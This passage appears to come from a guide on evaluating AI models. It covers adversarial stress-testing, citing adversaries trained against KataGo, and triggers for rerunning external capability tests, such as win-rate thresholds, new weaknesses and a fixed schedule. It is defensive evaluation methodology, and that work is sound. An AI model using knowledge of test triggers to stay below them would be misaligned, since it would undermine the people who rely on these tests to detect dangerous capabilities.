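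Training an adversary can take a lot of compute, as it did for some of those used against KataGo. A developer could therefore reserve this test for versions it plans to release or give important work, and should report how much effort went into the attack.

Only external tests can show that a model has reached a threshold, but they are usually the slowest measurement. Faster measurements can help a laboratory decide when to run them. It might repeat the external tests when the newest version scores above 64% against the last fully tested one, when its success rate against frozen or held-out opponents jumps, or when an adversary finds a new kind of weakness. It should also repeat them on a fixed schedule, because a model can gain a dangerous ability that never affects its results in the game.
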